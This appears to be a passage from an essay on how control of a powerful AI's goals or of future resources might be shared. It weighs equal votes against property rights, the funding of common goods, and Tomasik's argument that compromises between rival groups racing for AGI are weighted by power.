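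Another defence of the rule was that people without much power could unite behind it. If some of them insist on adding animals, others future generations and others their dead ancestors, they may never agree on anything, and the powerful will get their way. This seems a better argument than the prediction that rivals will choose equality on their own. The rule's success would then depend on how many people supported it.

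Letting everyone keep what they have competes with equality as the obvious rule. It is just as simple, and courts and governments already enforce it. Bostrom relies on this when he argues that property rights are sturdier than a new scheme. Rivals may find it easier to agree to keep existing property rights in factories and land. An equal say is the more natural starting point for things that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars, or that nobody can divide, such as the goals of a single powerful AI.

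#### Equal shares or a common decision

People could apply the rule by voting on one set of goals for the AI, or by dividing the future into equal parts and letting each person direct one. Dividing the future would protect minorities, as markets do, but some things that people value may get too little support unless people pay for them together.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* examines this problem with an example. Suppose each of the hundred people in the valley has one unit to spend. A unit spent on private wants is worth 1 to the person who spends it, while a unit spent on preserving a forest is worth 0.1 to every person in the valley. If people decide separately, nobody pays for the forest, because each would give up 1 to gain 0.1. If they vote to spend everything on the forest, the result is worth 10 to each person.

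Even if resources are spread among many people, they also have to agree to spend resources on the forest together to save it. Concentrating resources makes the problem worse. If one person owned all 100 units, he would get ten times as much from spending them on himself as on the forest, and he would have no one to make an agreement with.

Forethought's researchers tried various assumptions about people's preferences. Under most of them, coordination and a wider distribution of power led to more spending on things that people value in common. They also found plausible exceptions. For example, the result may fail if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, which is one way to model how people behave today.

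### What powerful people would agree to

The disagreement over equal votes is partly about how bargaining works. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines two groups racing to control the first AGI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to keep the animals in them from suffering. Each has an even chance of winning and values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

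The animal welfare group and the ecologists could make a deal. The animal welfare group could remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keep some of every species. Each side might value this outcome at 60, so both would prefer it to racing.

Tomasik thinks what each side can get in such a deal depends on how likely it would be to win a fight. He concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", regardless of people's intuitions about fairness and democracy.

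The size of the possible losses matters as well. Suppose the valley's large owner and the other ninety-nine people consider fighting over all 100 units, and he has a 60% chance of winning. Each side wants as many units as it can get. (The example is the author's.)

| | Large owner expects from a fight | Others expect from a fight | Would he prefer equal division, which gives him 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
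| The fight destroys 10 units | 54 | 36 | No |
| The fight destroys 99 units | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |

If a fight would destroy almost everything, even the stronger side would rather divide the valley equally than fight. This supports Habryka's view that a dangerous enough race makes equality possible. But the large owner would also accept a deal that gave him 99 units and left 1 for everyone else, and the others would still do better than if they fought. The danger makes many deals possible, so people need some other reason to choose the equal one. Habryka thinks that reason is its simplicity, while the sceptical commenter expects the powerful to choose a deal that suits them.

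Some people would not accept any compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks that doubling the size of a happy mind makes it four times as valuable. To this person, half of all resources would be worth only a quarter as much as all of them, so an even chance of getting everything would be better. Tomasik thinks that such people are rare and that most people value each further gain less, which gives them more reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble.

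#### Feasible or right?

Tomasik's claim is about which agreements people are likely to make. He says a person can still give everyone equal weight in their own values, even though the final deal will give more to the powerful. The large owner can get a better deal by buying better weapons, but this does not strengthen his claim to the valley.

Feasibility still affects what people should do. Someone who counts everyone equally may have good reason to accept an unequal deal if holding out for equality would start a war. They can still think the deal unfair, like a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection, and they would have good reason to change it if the balance of power later shifted.

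A compromise weighted by power doesn't have to be weighted by property. Tomasik counts political, cultural and technological resources as power, as well as financial ones. A deal made while voters can still choose their governments might give ordinary people much more influence than their property alone would.

Power can also change while people negotiate. Tomasik advises groups that expect to become stronger not to settle too early for too little. By the same reasoning, groups that expect to become weaker should try to settle soon. Trammell and Ho warn that fewer options may be politically feasible later, and workers whose bargaining power depends on jobs that AI could take over have the most to lose by waiting.
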